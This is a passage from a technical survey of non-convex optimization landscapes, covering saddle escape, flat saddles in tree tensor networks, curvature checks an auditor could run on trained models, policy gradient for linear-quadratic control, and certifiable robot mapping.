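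Many optimizers choose the step size by line search, which starts from a trial step and shrinks it until the loss falls enough. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) extends the saddle-avoidance result to line search, for almost every trial step and almost every starting point. The result cannot cover every trial step, because on one function a trial step of exactly 1 takes gradient descent directly to a strict saddle from any starting point more than two units from the origin.

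Avoiding saddles does not guarantee that gradient descent converges, because the loss may have no minimum, as with the logistic loss on separable data. A full proof must also show that the parameters converge. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves this for a network of two rectified linear units under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. From almost every starting point, both weight vectors stay nonzero, and each converges to a different one of the two target vectors.

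Gradient descent rarely converges to flatter saddles either. The function ½(uvw − 1)² has a flat saddle at the origin. Gradient flow on it changes u², v² and w² at the same rate, so their differences stay constant, and a run can reach the origin only if the three squares start equal. The set of such starting points again has zero volume. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) treats a wider class of flat saddles. Flatness mainly affects how long descent takes to escape.

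### How long the escape takes

Leaving a single strict saddle is quick. If the offset from the saddle grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, an offset of one millionth takes about 145 steps to reach a size of one, and an offset of one trillionth takes only twice as long.

Gradient descent can take much longer to escape a chain of saddles than a single one. Suppose each saddle has its own escape direction, and the coordinates along the later directions shrink while descent is near the earlier saddles. If they shrink as fast as they will later grow, regrowing them at the next saddle takes as long as everything that came before. The total time then doubles at each saddle, and thirty saddles multiply it by about a billion. Simon Du and others used a chain of this kind in 2017 to prove that plain gradient descent can take exponential time even when every saddle is strict.

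A small random push at each step removes the problem. The pushes keep every coordinate from shrinking much below the size of a push, so each saddle takes roughly the same time to escape, and the total time grows in proportion to the number of saddles. Theorists have used this to prove that noisy gradient descent escapes strict saddles in polynomial time. Ordinary training is also noisy, because it computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples (a minibatch), but nothing ensures that this noise is equally strong in all directions.

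The polynomial bounds require strict saddles, as Furman and colleagues point out. If the loss falls as sᵏ along the escape direction, with k above 2, descent moves at a speed proportional to sᵏ⁻¹, so the escape time from an initial offset s₀ grows as 1/s₀ᵏ⁻² rather than as log(1/s₀). For an offset of 0.001, the logarithm is about 7, while 1/s₀ᵏ⁻² is 1,000 for k = 3 and 10²⁴ for k = 10.

### Tree tensor networks

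In September 2026, Furman and colleagues showed that saddles can be this flat or far flatter in a model whose landscape is benign in the conditional sense defined earlier.

The model is a tree in which each node uses a table of trainable weights to combine the vectors from its children into one vector for its parent. The combination is linear in each input separately, just as the product xy is linear in x and in y. A tree without branches is a deep linear network, and adding branches lets it compute logical functions. The vector (1, 0) stands for the bit 0 and (0, 1) for the bit 1. An AND node has 2 × 2 × 2 weights, with a 1 wherever the third index is the AND of the first two and a 0 elsewhere. Nodes like this one can reproduce any Boolean formula that uses each variable once. The loss is half the mean squared error over all possible inputs, and the theorem assumes that some setting of the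 weights reproduces the target exactly.

The theorem covers only minimum-norm settings, those with the smallest sum of squared weights among all settings that compute the same function. In the two-parameter model, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are the minimum-norm settings for x → x. For trees, the condition is equivalent to a balance between the weights at the two ends of each branch, which is easy to check. A network that starts balanced stays balanced under gradient flow, for the same reason that u² − v² stayed constant above.

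Weight decay pushes an unbalanced network toward balance exponentially fast, and Furman and colleagues cite this as a reason to consider the condition natural. But the theorem doesn't hold once the weight-decay penalty is added to the loss. Deep linear networks are unbranched trees, and when they have three or more layers, the penalty creates a false minimum where all the weights are zero.

Under these conditions, every minimum-norm local minimum has zero loss. The proof also explains where the flat saddles come from. At any minimum-norm critical point with positive loss, there is a connected group of N nodes whose branches use fewer dimensions than they have. Furman and colleagues move all N nodes by an amount t into the unused dimensions. The output changes only when all of them move together, because an unmoved neighbor would multiply the new component by zero. The change is tᴺ times a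 pattern chosen to reduce the error. For small t, the loss falls in proportion to tᴺ, so the point is not a local minimum. At the origin of ½(uvw − 1)², N is 3, and setting all three weights to t changes the loss by −t³ + t⁶/2.

The proof assistant Lean has checked this theorem, together with a companion result that every critical point above the lowest loss leaves some of the network's capacity unused. AI models wrote the formal proofs. The work exposed a gap for an all-zero target, which the authors closed. Lean can't check whether the formal statements match the paper's, so the authors compared them themselves.

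The assumptions are hard to drop. In one counterexample, a network reproduces two of the target's three components and has superfluous weights, with a sum of squares of 14 where 8 would be enough. It is at a false minimum, because any move toward the third component creates larger errors elsewhere. False minima also appear when the network cannot represent the target exactly, which is probably usual with real data. Without the norm condition, every non-optimal setting still has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises, but the path may first cross a long flat stretch.

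#### Parity

The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A tree with n − 1 nodes can compute it exactly. Now set every weight to ½. The network gives the value ½ to both possible answers on every input, so it is guessing. This setting is a critical point, and near it a move of length r lowers the loss by at most

C·r^(n/2 + 1),

where C does not depend on r. Furman and colleagues call this a saddle of order at least n/2, on a scale where a strict saddle has order 1. The bottom nodes of the tree each read two bits, and parity is uncorrelated with any function that ignores even one bit. All n/2 bottom nodes and the root must therefore change before the output correlates with the target at all. For 64 bits the exponent is 33, so apart from the constant, a move of length 0.1 gains at most 10⁻³³. The authors conjecture that the true order is n − 2, and they checked this numerically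 for 4 and 8 bits.

A separate and much older argument by Michael Kearns implies that gradient descent cannot learn parities in polynomial time. He studied statistical-query learners, which never see individual examples and receive only averages over the data distribution, to limited precision. Gradient descent on the full loss is such a learner, since a gradient is an average. If the target is the parity of an unknown subset of the n bits, there are 2ⁿ candidates. Any two candidates are uncorrelated, so the answer to any one query is nearly the same for almost all of them, and each answer rules out very few. The bound needs no unproved conjecture. It applies to every model that can express parities, including ordinary networks with rectified linear units, and later work extended it to minibatch training with limits on batch size and precision.

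The hardness comes from how gradient descent gathers information. A program that processes individual examples can find the subset from slightly more than n of them by solving linear equations modulo 2.

Nobody has proved that the flat saddle causes the hardness. Kearns's bound concerns parity over an unknown subset of the bits, while the saddle occurs for one fixed function, the parity of all n bits. Furman and colleagues only suggest that saddles of this type slow descent on the hard targets. Whatever its cause, the hardness is awkward for a safety argument. Every minimum that a balanced run could reach computes the target exactly on every input, so the first and fourth claims hold about as strongly as they could, but on some targets training still does not reach such a minimum in any reasonable time.

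### From the population to the sample

The tree theorem concerns the population loss. If the loss is smooth, the loss on a large enough sample usually has the same benign shape, because the strict-saddle property tolerates small changes in the gradient and Hessian. If the population loss has curvature −γ along some direction at a saddle, and the sample Hessian differs from the population Hessian by less than γ, the sample loss also curves downward there. The sample loss has no critical point wherever the population gradient is larger than the difference between the two gradients. When the differences are small enough, it has exactly one critical point near each population minimum with positive curvature in every direction. These differences typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

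A flat saddle has no such margin. For example, the function −t³ has a flat critical point at zero that is not a minimum. If sampling adds a term a·t², where a is random with mean zero, zero becomes a false minimum whenever a is positive, however small. Smoothness alone therefore does not rule out false minima, and the flat saddles of deep linear networks and tree tensor networks need separate treatment.

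Kinks remove the margin that would otherwise keep a small perturbation from turning a strict saddle into a local minimum. In the one-parameter example from Wang and colleagues, −t² + a|t|, a positive a creates a pit that extends a/2 to each side of zero and is a²/4 deep. With 10,000 samples, a is typically about 0.01, so the pit is only 0.000025 deep, but it is as likely to form as with ten samples. Replacing |t| with √(t² + 0.01) rounds off the kink. A pit then forms only if a exceeds 0.2, and the probability of that is about 2% with 100 samples and 0.003% with 400.

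Robust phase retrieval behaves like the version with the kink. The paper, from November 2026, proves that in any fixed dimension d of four or more, the expected number of false minima grows with the sample size n, at least as fast as n^(d/2 − 1). The false minima in the proof lie close to a sphere of population saddles perpendicular to the vector that training should recover, so they carry almost no information about that vector. The paper's lower bound of 0.136 on the probability of a false minimum is conservative, since more than half of the random draws in four dimensions, with 12 to 64 measurements, had one.

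These false minima seem to trap few runs in practice. Wang and colleagues ran a noisy descent method in 100 dimensions from starts near the saddle sphere. The recovery rate rose sharply once there were about four times as many measurements as dimensions, and the starting distance from the sphere made little difference. An engineer can reasonably accept this evidence, but the second claim of a guarantee that rests on the absence of false minima still no longer holds, and the guarantee would need a proof that the method avoids them.

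The second claim matters less when training uses each example only once, as language-model training often does. Each minibatch of fresh examples gives an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, so training is noisy gradient descent on the population loss. The noise can also move training out of a false minimum, though the expected escape time grows exponentially with the ratio of barrier height to noise strength. At a ratio of 10 the exponential factor is about 22,000, and at 20 it is nearly 500 million.

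### Where real training runs stop

In a convergence proof, the gradient tends to zero. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet datasets, and two language models, BERT (110 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). They computed the gradient on the whole training set for the classifiers and on batches of 100,000 examples for the language models, so minibatch noise had little effect on the measurements.

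| Model and data | Gradient norm during training |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | fell |
| BERT on C4 (web text) | fell with the better optimizer, AdamW |
| GPT-2 on the Pile (mixed text) | hardly fell |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | rose |

The loss kept improving in all four cases, so on ImageNet it improved even as the model moved away from the condition that defines a critical point.

More recent measurements on language models are consistent with this. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a 120-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens and saw the gradient norm more than double toward the end. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens, whose gradient norm drifted upward throughout the run. A change to the output layer slowed the drift but did not stop it. Both results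 are limited as evidence because norms logged during training normally come from single minibatches. As Defazio notes, noise dominates these norms, and they would not fall to zero even at a minimum.

Defazio traces the late rise to normalization layers, which rescale the signal inside a network to a fixed size. Multiplying the weights in front of such a layer by 10 does not change the function, but it divides the gradient by 10 and the curvature by 100. Weight decay shrinks these weights while gradient steps enlarge them, and the two effects balance when

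‖gradient‖ / ‖weights‖ = √(2λ/η),

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and η the step size. Training schedules reduce η toward zero at the end, and a hundredfold reduction raises the balancing ratio tenfold. Adjusting the weight decay to compensate removed most of the rise and also lowered the loss. The size of the gradient thus depends partly on the scale of the weights, which has no effect on the model's behavior.

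Combining normalization with weight decay can also leave the training objective without any critical points. Scaling all the weights in front of a normalization layer by the same factor does not change the loss, so the gradient of the loss is perpendicular to the weight vector, while the gradient of the weight-decay penalty points along it. Perpendicular vectors cannot cancel, so Ahn and colleagues conclude that the total gradient can be zero only if those weights are all zero. Practical normalization layers add a small constant that makes critical points possible, but these are so sharp that descent with ordinary step sizes can't settle at them. The function the network computes may still settle, since it depends only on the direction of the weights, so a landscape theorem for such networks would have to be about directions.

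AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, applies weight decay outside the gradient and rescales each coordinate separately, so a point where it converges need not be a critical point of the loss, with or without an L2 penalty. In some attention models, the loss has no minimum at finite weights, and when training is a game, the players may cycle forever.

Step sizes in practice are also often too large for the standard proofs, which assume that the curvature stays below 2/η, where η is the step size, so that every step lowers the loss. Ahn and colleagues trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 2/30, which puts the limit at 30. The curvature rose until it hovered around or above the limit, and the loss kept falling over the long run despite many small increases. The same training diverged when they removed the nonlinear units. Nonlinear networks seem to tolerate large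 steps because their loss flattens out away from the minimum, which keeps a run that overshoots from diverging.

### What an auditor could check

To check whether training reached a minimum of a loss that a theorem describes, an auditor can compute the norm of the loss's gradient and the smallest eigenvalue of its Hessian at the trained model. If the gradient norm is near zero and the eigenvalue is not clearly negative, the model may be at a minimum.

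Estimating the gradient accurately requires a large batch. Averaging over B examples divides the noise by √B, so if the noise in one example is 100 times the true gradient, even 10,000 examples leave noise as large as the true gradient. Noise also inflates the measured norm, which the auditor can avoid by computing gradients on two independent batches and taking their inner product, whose expected value is the squared norm of the true gradient. In normalized layers, multiplying the gradient norm by the weight norm gives a measure that does not depend on the scale of the weights.

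For a model with 100 billion parameters, the Hessian has 10²² entries, far too many to store. But the auditor only needs its effect on chosen directions. For a direction v,

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / (2ε),

with a small ε. An exact version of this Hessian-vector product costs about two backward passes through the network, according to *Taming Curvature* (2026). The Lanczos method combines many such products into estimates of the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

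Estimating curvature is feasible for large models. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, estimated hundreds of the leading Hessian eigenvalues of a 70-billion-parameter language model on one machine with eight GPUs. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, reached 100 billion parameters. In one of their tests on a 32-billion-parameter model, with a batch of only 80, each Hessian-vector product took 22 seconds on eight GPUs. At that speed, a hundred products would take under 40 minutes. They also found that a common approximation that ignores the curvature between different blocks of parameters can have an error as large as the quantity it estimates.

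The check is better at rejecting a point than at confirming one. For any v of length one, the curvature along v is at least the smallest eigenvalue, so a single direction with clearly negative curvature proves that the model is not at a minimum. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model is at a minimum. In a model with 100 billion parameters, a random v typically has an overlap of about three millionths with any particular direction, which the method has to amplify. Rounding errors also hide weak curvature. Granziol and Juarev put the typical error of a product at about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in training.

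Kinks can also cause the opposite error, making the auditor reject a true local minimum. For example, −t² + 0.01|t| has a local minimum at zero, but with ε = 0.1 the formula gives a curvature of −1.9 there, because it uses gradients from either side of a pit much narrower than ε.

Even an accurate result is only as useful as the theorem behind it, since no real run ends exactly at a critical point. For the two-parameter loss, a short calculation gives a bound that tolerates a near miss: if the gradient norm is at most g and the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is at least −½, then

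|uv − 1| ≤ √3·g.

A gradient norm of 0.001 therefore limits the error to 0.17% of the input. Both conditions are necessary. At u = v = 0.0005, the gradient norm is only 0.0007, but the model's output is almost zero, and the failure is visible only in the eigenvalue, which is close to −1. A useful theorem for a large model would need a bound of this form with constants that the auditor can calculate.

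The gradient of a transformer's training loss can be small even when the model has learned the wrong algorithm. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies a simplified transformer that has to predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones. Some parameter settings use fewer preceding tokens than the task requires and so don't solve it, but the gradient at these settings still tends to zero as the sequences get longer and the weights larger. An auditor who measured only the gradient could not tell such a model from one that had finished learning.

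Both parts of the check can pass at a flat saddle. The parity network with every weight at ½ has zero gradient and no negative curvature, although its output is no better than guessing. The auditor can tell that this point is not a global minimum because its loss is 1/8 and the auditor knows that zero is attainable. Nobody knows the lowest attainable loss for a language model, so the auditor would need a theorem that rules out flat saddles.

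## Controllers and robot perception with optimality guarantees

Unlike developers of language models, control engineers can often compute the lowest objective value that a controller can attain. They also choose the objective so that a low value means good behavior, which makes the fourth claim, that every minimum has the wanted property, much easier to establish. In control, and in a branch of robot perception that uses similar mathematics, optimality already implies something definite about what a machine does.

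### A controller with one parameter

Take a machine whose state is a single number x, its distance from where it should be. At each step the controller applies a push u, and the next state is x' = x + u. The controller is u = −kx, so the gain k is its only parameter. The cost adds up x² + u² over all future steps, which penalizes error and effort equally. Each step multiplies the state by 1 − k, so from a start at x = 1 the cost is a geometric series:

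J(k) = (1 + k²)(1 + (1 − k)² + (1 − k)⁴ + …) = (1 + k²)/(2k − k²), for 0 < k < 2.

Outside this range the series diverges, so the cost is infinite. Within the range, the derivative of the cost is zero only where k² + k − 1 = 0, at k ≈ 0.618. The cost there is about 1.618, and each step shrinks the state to 0.382 of its previous size.

An engineer most wants the controller to be stable, meaning that the state returns to zero. Every controller with a finite cost is stable, because the squared states can have a finite sum only if the states tend to zero. Training therefore doesn't have to reach the minimum to produce a stable controller. If the cost is at most 5, k lies between 0.107 and 1.56, so the state shrinks by at least 10% per step.

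This is the smallest case of the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). In general, the state x and the push u are vectors, the system is x' = Ax + Bu, and the controller is u = −Kx. The cost per step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R weight error and effort.

### Gradient domination

The cost J is convex when the controller has a single gain, but with several gains it usually isn't, and neither is the set of stable controllers. For example, let x' = x + u again, but with two components. One choice of K makes each step send (x₁, x₂) to (4x₂, 0), and another sends it to (0, 4x₁). Both controllers bring every state to zero within two steps, but their average sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 2x₁), which doubles the state (1, 1) at every step.

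Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that gradient descent finds the best controller anyway. Write C(K) for the cost and K* for the best controller. Their main inequality is

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ‖∇C(K)‖², with λ = s/(σ²r).

Here σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of x₀x₀ᵀ over the starting states x₀, r is the smallest eigenvalue of R, and s is the largest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ, summed over all steps, under the best controller. Mathematicians call this property gradient domination. It is stronger than a benign landscape because it excludes saddles as well as false minima, so an auditor would not need to check the curvature. It also limits the excess cost when the gradient is small but not zero. In the scalar example λ is about 1.17, so a gradient of 0.01 limits the excess cost to about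 0.00012.

Gradient domination alone does not guarantee that gradient descent converges, because the cost is so steep near the edge of the stable range that a single step can leave the range. At k = 0.1 the slope is about −49, and one step with η = 0.1 takes the gain to about 5, where the system is unstable. Fazel and colleagues therefore assume a stable starting controller and limit the step size. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) explains that this is enough because the cost is smooth on the set of controllers whose cost is below any fixed value, and the excess cost there shrinks by a constant factor per step.

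Fazel and colleagues also show that the method works when A and B are unknown, by estimating gradients from simulated runs. *Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) covers mildly nonlinear systems, provided descent starts from the solution for the linear part.

The starting states must cover every direction, or σ is zero and the inequality gives no useful bound. Suppose two copies of the scalar system run side by side, and every training run starts at (1, 0). A gain of 0.618 on the first copy and 3 on the second then achieves the lowest possible cost, because the second component never leaves zero. But any disturbance to that component would double in size at every step. A finite cost therefore implies stability only if the training runs would reveal any instability.

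The rest of the guarantee depends on the model. If the real push is b times as strong as the model assumes, the optimal gain of 0.618 has a wide margin and keeps the system stable for any b between 0 and about 3.2. Limits on the push are more serious. In the system x' = 2x + u, a motor that can't push harder than 1 can't bring back any state beyond 1, whatever the gain. The landscape theorem still holds for the linear model, but the fifth claim, that the property holds in deployment, is false for the machine.

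### Controllers that see only part of the state

Real sensors are noisy and rarely measure everything. The linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem adds random noise to both the system and the measurements. The controller then needs an internal memory to estimate the state, which changes the landscape.

*Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I* (Zheng, Pai and Tang, 2023) analyzes a small example in continuous time. The system is dx/dt = −x + u + noise, and the measurement is y = x + noise. The controller has a memory ξ with dξ/dt = aξ + by, and it applies u = cξ. The cost is the long-run average of x² + u². At a = −1, b = c = 0, the controller always applies u = 0. The gradient is zero there, even though the cost is 0.5 and the best controller achieves about 0.485. The Hessian has eigenvalues 0.25, 0 and −0.25, so the point is a strict saddle. The saddle arises because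 the cost depends on b and c only through their product, and ½(uv − 1)² has a saddle for the same reason.

Zheng and colleagues prove that a critical point is globally optimal if the controller is non-degenerate. The controller's memory here has as many components as the system's state, and for LQG, non-degenerate means that the matrix of long-run correlations between the two is invertible. Roughly, the memory has to contain some information about every part of the state. The do-nothing controller fails this condition because its memory doesn't depend on the measurements.

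The theorem does not determine whether a degenerate controller is optimal. Some are globally optimal, while others are suboptimal critical points. A simple way to construct a candidate for a suboptimal critical point is to start with any critical point among controllers with a smaller memory and add memory components that decay on their own and connect to nothing else. The enlarged controller is also a critical point and has the same cost.

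Descent can approach a degenerate saddle and slow down there, even though the degenerate controllers form a set of measure zero and a random controller is almost surely not one of them. Near b = c = 0 the gradient is tiny while the cost is 3% above the minimum, so gradient domination fails and an auditor has to check the curvature again.

The cost also doesn't reliably show when a system is close to instability. When a = 0, b = −ε and c = ε in the example, the cost approaches 0.5 as ε shrinks, even though at ε = 0 the memory never decays and the system is no longer stable. With ε = 0.01, a disturbance to the memory takes about 10,000 time units to fade by two thirds, but this hardly affects the cost. In the scalar LQR problem, by contrast, the cost grows without limit as the system approaches instability.

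*On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* (Fallah, Toso and Anderson, 2025) recovers gradient domination by replacing the controller's memory with a record of the last p control inputs and measurements. With an infinite record, the LQG problem becomes an LQR problem. A finite record adds an error that shrinks geometrically as p grows. The result covers only controllers that apply a gain to the state estimate of a Kalman filter, the optimal estimator for the model, so much of the solution is built in from the start. It also requires a condition on which states the closed-loop system can reach.

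Even an optimal LQG controller has no guaranteed stability margin (Zheng, Pai and Tang, 2024, *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part II*). John Doyle showed this in 1978 with a two-state system. In his example, if the state weight and the system noise intensity are both 60, the optimal controller becomes unstable once the actuator is just over 1% stronger than the model assumes. A machine can therefore fail because of a small error in the model, even if every step of the argument from landscape to optimum is correct.

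### Worst-case disturbances and convex lifting

Fragility of this kind was one reason engineers developed H-infinity control, which replaces random noise with an adversary. It minimizes the largest response that any disturbance of limited energy can cause. If the model is right, a bound on that response therefore holds for every such disturbance, including those absent from training.

Taking a maximum makes the cost non-differentiable at some points, so Zheng and colleagues use Clarke stationarity, a generalized notion of critical point. They again prove that non-degenerate critical points are globally optimal. The claim that degenerate controllers have measure zero is only a conjecture in this setting. When the controller has access to the full state, all stable LQR and H-infinity controllers are non-degenerate under standard assumptions.

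The proofs use a technique that Zheng and colleagues call extended convex lifting, which adds variables until the problem becomes convex. One of their examples is small enough to follow in full. The system is dx/dt = −x + u + w, where w is the disturbance, and the controller is u = kx with k < 1. The response is the accumulated value of 0.1x² + u², and the cost is the square root of its worst case when w has unit energy:

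J(k) = √(0.1 + k²)/(1 − k).

This function is not convex, since it levels off toward 1 as k goes to minus infinity. Now add a variable s > 0, set y = ks, and define

g(s, y) = (0.1s² + y² + 1)/(2(s − y)).

For every s, g is at least J(k), and the two are equal at s = 1/√(0.1 + k²). The function g is also convex, because its numerator is a squared length and its denominator is linear and positive.

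If k is not optimal, we can start at the pair (s, y) where g equals J(k) and move in a straight line toward the minimum of g. By convexity, g falls at least in proportion to the distance moved. Since k = y/s changes smoothly and J(k) stays at or below g, J must also fall at a nonzero rate, so k is not a critical point. The only critical point is therefore the optimum, k = −0.1, where J is about 0.30 and the response has at most 9% of the disturbance's energy. The same reasoning works for non-smooth objectives, because the argument does not require J to be differentiable and a convex function can have kinks without having false minima.

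Controllers with memory need a further set of auxiliary variables, because the same controller has many descriptions that differ only in the coordinates used for its memory. For some of these controllers, no lifted point attains the cost exactly, so the straight line has no starting point. These controllers are, in general, the degenerate points.

### Problems with finitely many states and actions

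Policy gradient methods, which run gradient descent on the expected cost of a policy, also work outside linear systems. In the tabular case, there are finitely many states and actions, and the policy has separate action probabilities for every state. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) proves that every critical point of the cost is globally optimal in this case, if the starting states cover every state that an optimal policy visits. Developers also use policy gradient methods to train language models on human preferences, but there the reward is a learned approximation.

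Their proof uses policy improvement, a classical step that picks the best action in each state on the assumption that the old policy takes over afterward. The policy class must be closed under this step, and the one-step problem must have no suboptimal critical points. It is not enough for the class to contain the optimal policy, as their example with two states shows. Staying in the left state costs 1 per period, staying in the right state costs nothing, and moving costs 2. Suppose the policy has to choose "right" with the same probability θ in both states. When the future counts almost as much as the present, the average cost is close to

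(1 − θ)(1 + 3θ).

The best choice is θ = 1, with cost zero. But from any start below θ = ⅓, descent goes to θ = 0, where the cost is 1 and any small change raises it. Giving each state its own probability removes this bad local minimum. Staying in the right-hand state has zero cost, so descent increases the probability of staying there, and moving there from the left-hand state then lowers the cost.

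Descent can still be very slow. The usual softmax parameterization turns unrestricted numbers into probabilities, and when those probabilities are near 0 or 1, changing the numbers barely changes the policy. Exploration is a separate problem. If a reward requires 30 correct choices between two actions, a random policy reaches it about once in a billion attempts, so the gradient is tiny. Bhandari and Russo avoid the exploration problem by assuming a simulator that can restart in all the important states. The engineer has to supply both this simulator and a cost that encodes the wanted behavior. Optimality then determines what the policy does.

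### Robot maps with a certificate

In simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), a robot maps its surroundings while inferring its own path from noisy measurements of how it moved and turned. The standard method estimates the robot's poses (its positions and orientations along the path) by minimizing a weighted sum of squared mismatches with the measurements. Rotations make this loss non-convex, and unlike the LQR cost, it has false minima. The guarantee instead comes from a test that can prove a particular answer globally optimal.

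A ring of 12 headings shows how the test works. Each heading is a unit vector in the plane, and the measured difference between neighbors is always zero. The objective is the sum of squared distances between neighboring vectors, which is zero when all of them are equal. But if each heading is turned 30 degrees from the last, so that the ring makes one full turn, the objective is at a false minimum. Its value is about 3.22, and no small change to the headings lowers it.

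If the vectors can leave the plane, the false minimum becomes a saddle. Unlike a loop around a circle, a loop around a sphere can come undone by slipping over the top. Raising all the vectors to height h, while keeping their length at 1, changes the cost to 3.22(1 − h²), which falls to zero at h = 1, where the vectors meet at the pole.

The certificate is a matrix. Let c be the list of one coordinate of all 12 vectors, and let L be the matrix for which the cost equals the sum of cᵀLc over the coordinates. At a critical point there are numbers λ₁, …, λ₁₂, the Lagrange multipliers, such that S = L − diag(λ₁, …, λ₁₂) sends every such c to zero. For any other unit vectors, in any number of dimensions,

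cost = λ₁ + … + λ₁₂ + Σ cᵀSc,

because the squared coordinates of each vector add up to 1. If S has no negative eigenvalue, no arrangement can cost less than the sum of the λᵢ, and the candidate costs exactly that. At the full turn, every λᵢ is 0.268 and S has the eigenvalue −0.268. Its eigenvector raises all the vectors equally, so the failed test also supplies the way out. When all headings agree, every λᵢ is zero, S equals L, and the test succeeds.

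#### SE-Sync

*SE-Sync* (Rosen, Carlone and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a practical algorithm for full poses in two and three dimensions. It represents the rotations in a few extra dimensions and searches for a second-order critical point. This is the low-rank approach from matrix problems, with constraints that keep the factors orthonormal. If the solution leaves at least one dimension unused, it is a global minimum of the enlarged problem. Otherwise the algorithm adds a dimension and continues. In theory the number of rounds can grow with the number of poses, but one or two are usually enough.

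The answer also has to correspond to real rotations. Rosen and colleagues prove that it does whenever the noise is below some threshold, but their theorem gives no value for that threshold. In simulations with 1,000 poses, SE-Sync stayed exact up to rotation errors of about 15 degrees, roughly ten times what typical sensors produce. On six benchmarks with 1,661 to 10,195 poses, it took 3 to 37 seconds on a laptop, compared with 15 to 575 seconds for the standard Gauss-Newton method. Both methods found the same solutions from a good starting estimate, but only SE-Sync could verify that these solutions were optimal, to within one part in ten billion.

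In *Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization*, Xu, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) built the same kind of solver from a standard robotics library, which they say cuts development time from months to hours. Starting from random guesses, the solver certified its solutions to all 14 benchmarks with relative-pose or landmark-position measurements, in 0.06 to 188 seconds on one processor core. When both solvers started from the robot's own motion estimates, the library's ordinary local solver ended in a false minimum on five of the 14.

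| Benchmark | Poses | Cost, local solver | Cost, certified | Time, local solver | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 808 | 1,298 | 61 | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Torus | 5,000 | 52,760 | 24,230 | 3.9 s | 23.6 s |
| Cubicle | 5,750 | 2,380 | 717 | 3.9 s | 15.3 s |
| Rim | 10,093 | 15,100 | 5,461 | 6.5 s | 81.5 s |
| Victoria | 6,969 | 16,910 | 466 | 3.3 s | 11.5 s |

On the other nine, the local solver found the optimum and certification added little or no time.

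A certificate makes the first and third claims of a landscape guarantee unnecessary for the answer it covers, because it holds no matter how many false minima exist or how the search avoided them. Like formal verification of a single trained network, it applies only to the case checked, so a new set of measurements needs a new certificate.

In practice, Xu and colleagues apply the test with a tolerance, accepting eigenvalues down to −0.001 on these benchmarks. In the ring of headings, that tolerance would allow an excess cost of up to 0.012. It may also explain a result on Victoria, where one run from a random start passed the test with a cost of 468, although another certified solver had reached 466.

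Some measurements also make the enlarged problem too loose. When the robot measures only distances to landmarks, its optimum generally does not correspond to a real map. The optimal objective value is still a lower bound on the value for any map, so the solver can compute how far from optimal its answer might be. On eight such benchmarks, Xu and colleagues obtained maps within 13% of the bound, and all but one were within 6%.

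A certified map is the best fit to the measurements under an assumed model of their noise, but it can still be wrong. Suppose a robot follows an open path and overestimates each of 90 turns by one degree. Because the path never closes, the measurements are all consistent with each other. The certified map fits them exactly, yet its final heading is wrong by 90 degrees.

Gross errors, such as mistaking one corridor for another, are common, so robust estimators give less weight to measurements that fit badly. *Implementing Robust M-Estimators with Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization* (2026) combines such estimators with certificates. Each certificate covers the weighted least-squares problem for one choice of weights, so it does not prove that the weights are right.

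## Bad local minima in nonlinear neural networks

Most of the models so far compute linear functions of their inputs. Practical neural networks put a nonlinearity between the layers, most simply a rectified linear unit (ReLU). A single ReLU is enough to spoil the two-parameter example. Let the model be x → v·max(0, ux), let the target be max(0, x), and let x be standard Gaussian. Half the mean squared error is then

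¼(uv − 1)² for u > 0, and ¼(u²v² + 1) for u < 0.

For positive u, this is the old loss up to a factor. For negative u, the unit is active only on inputs where the target is zero, so the loss is lowest when the unit outputs zero. Every point with v = 0 and u < 0 is a local minimum with loss ¼, and gradient descent with small steps never moves u from negative to positive. Training therefore fails from at least half of all starting points drawn symmetrically around zero.

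In a wider network some units will start on the right side, but units can also hold each other in the wrong place.

### The orthonormal teacher

The standard test is a teacher-student problem in which the student network can match the teacher exactly. The teacher computes the sum of max(0, vₖ·x) over its k units, and the student has the same form with n units. The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is half the mean squared error over the whole distribution. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that this landscape has spurious minima when teacher and student both have between 6 and 20 units, even if the teacher's weight vectors are orthonormal (perpendicular to each other and of length one). Several theorists had hoped to prove that the landscape has no spurious minima.

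Their proof needed a computer because nobody knows how to solve for the zeros of the gradient. They ran gradient descent until it stalled at a point w with a loss well above zero. There they bounded three quantities in exact arithmetic: the gradient norm (at most ε), the smallest Hessian eigenvalue (at least λ) and the third-order variation of the loss nearby (at most B). By Taylor's theorem, moving a distance t in any direction u then gives

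F(w + tu) ≥ F(w) + t(λt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε).

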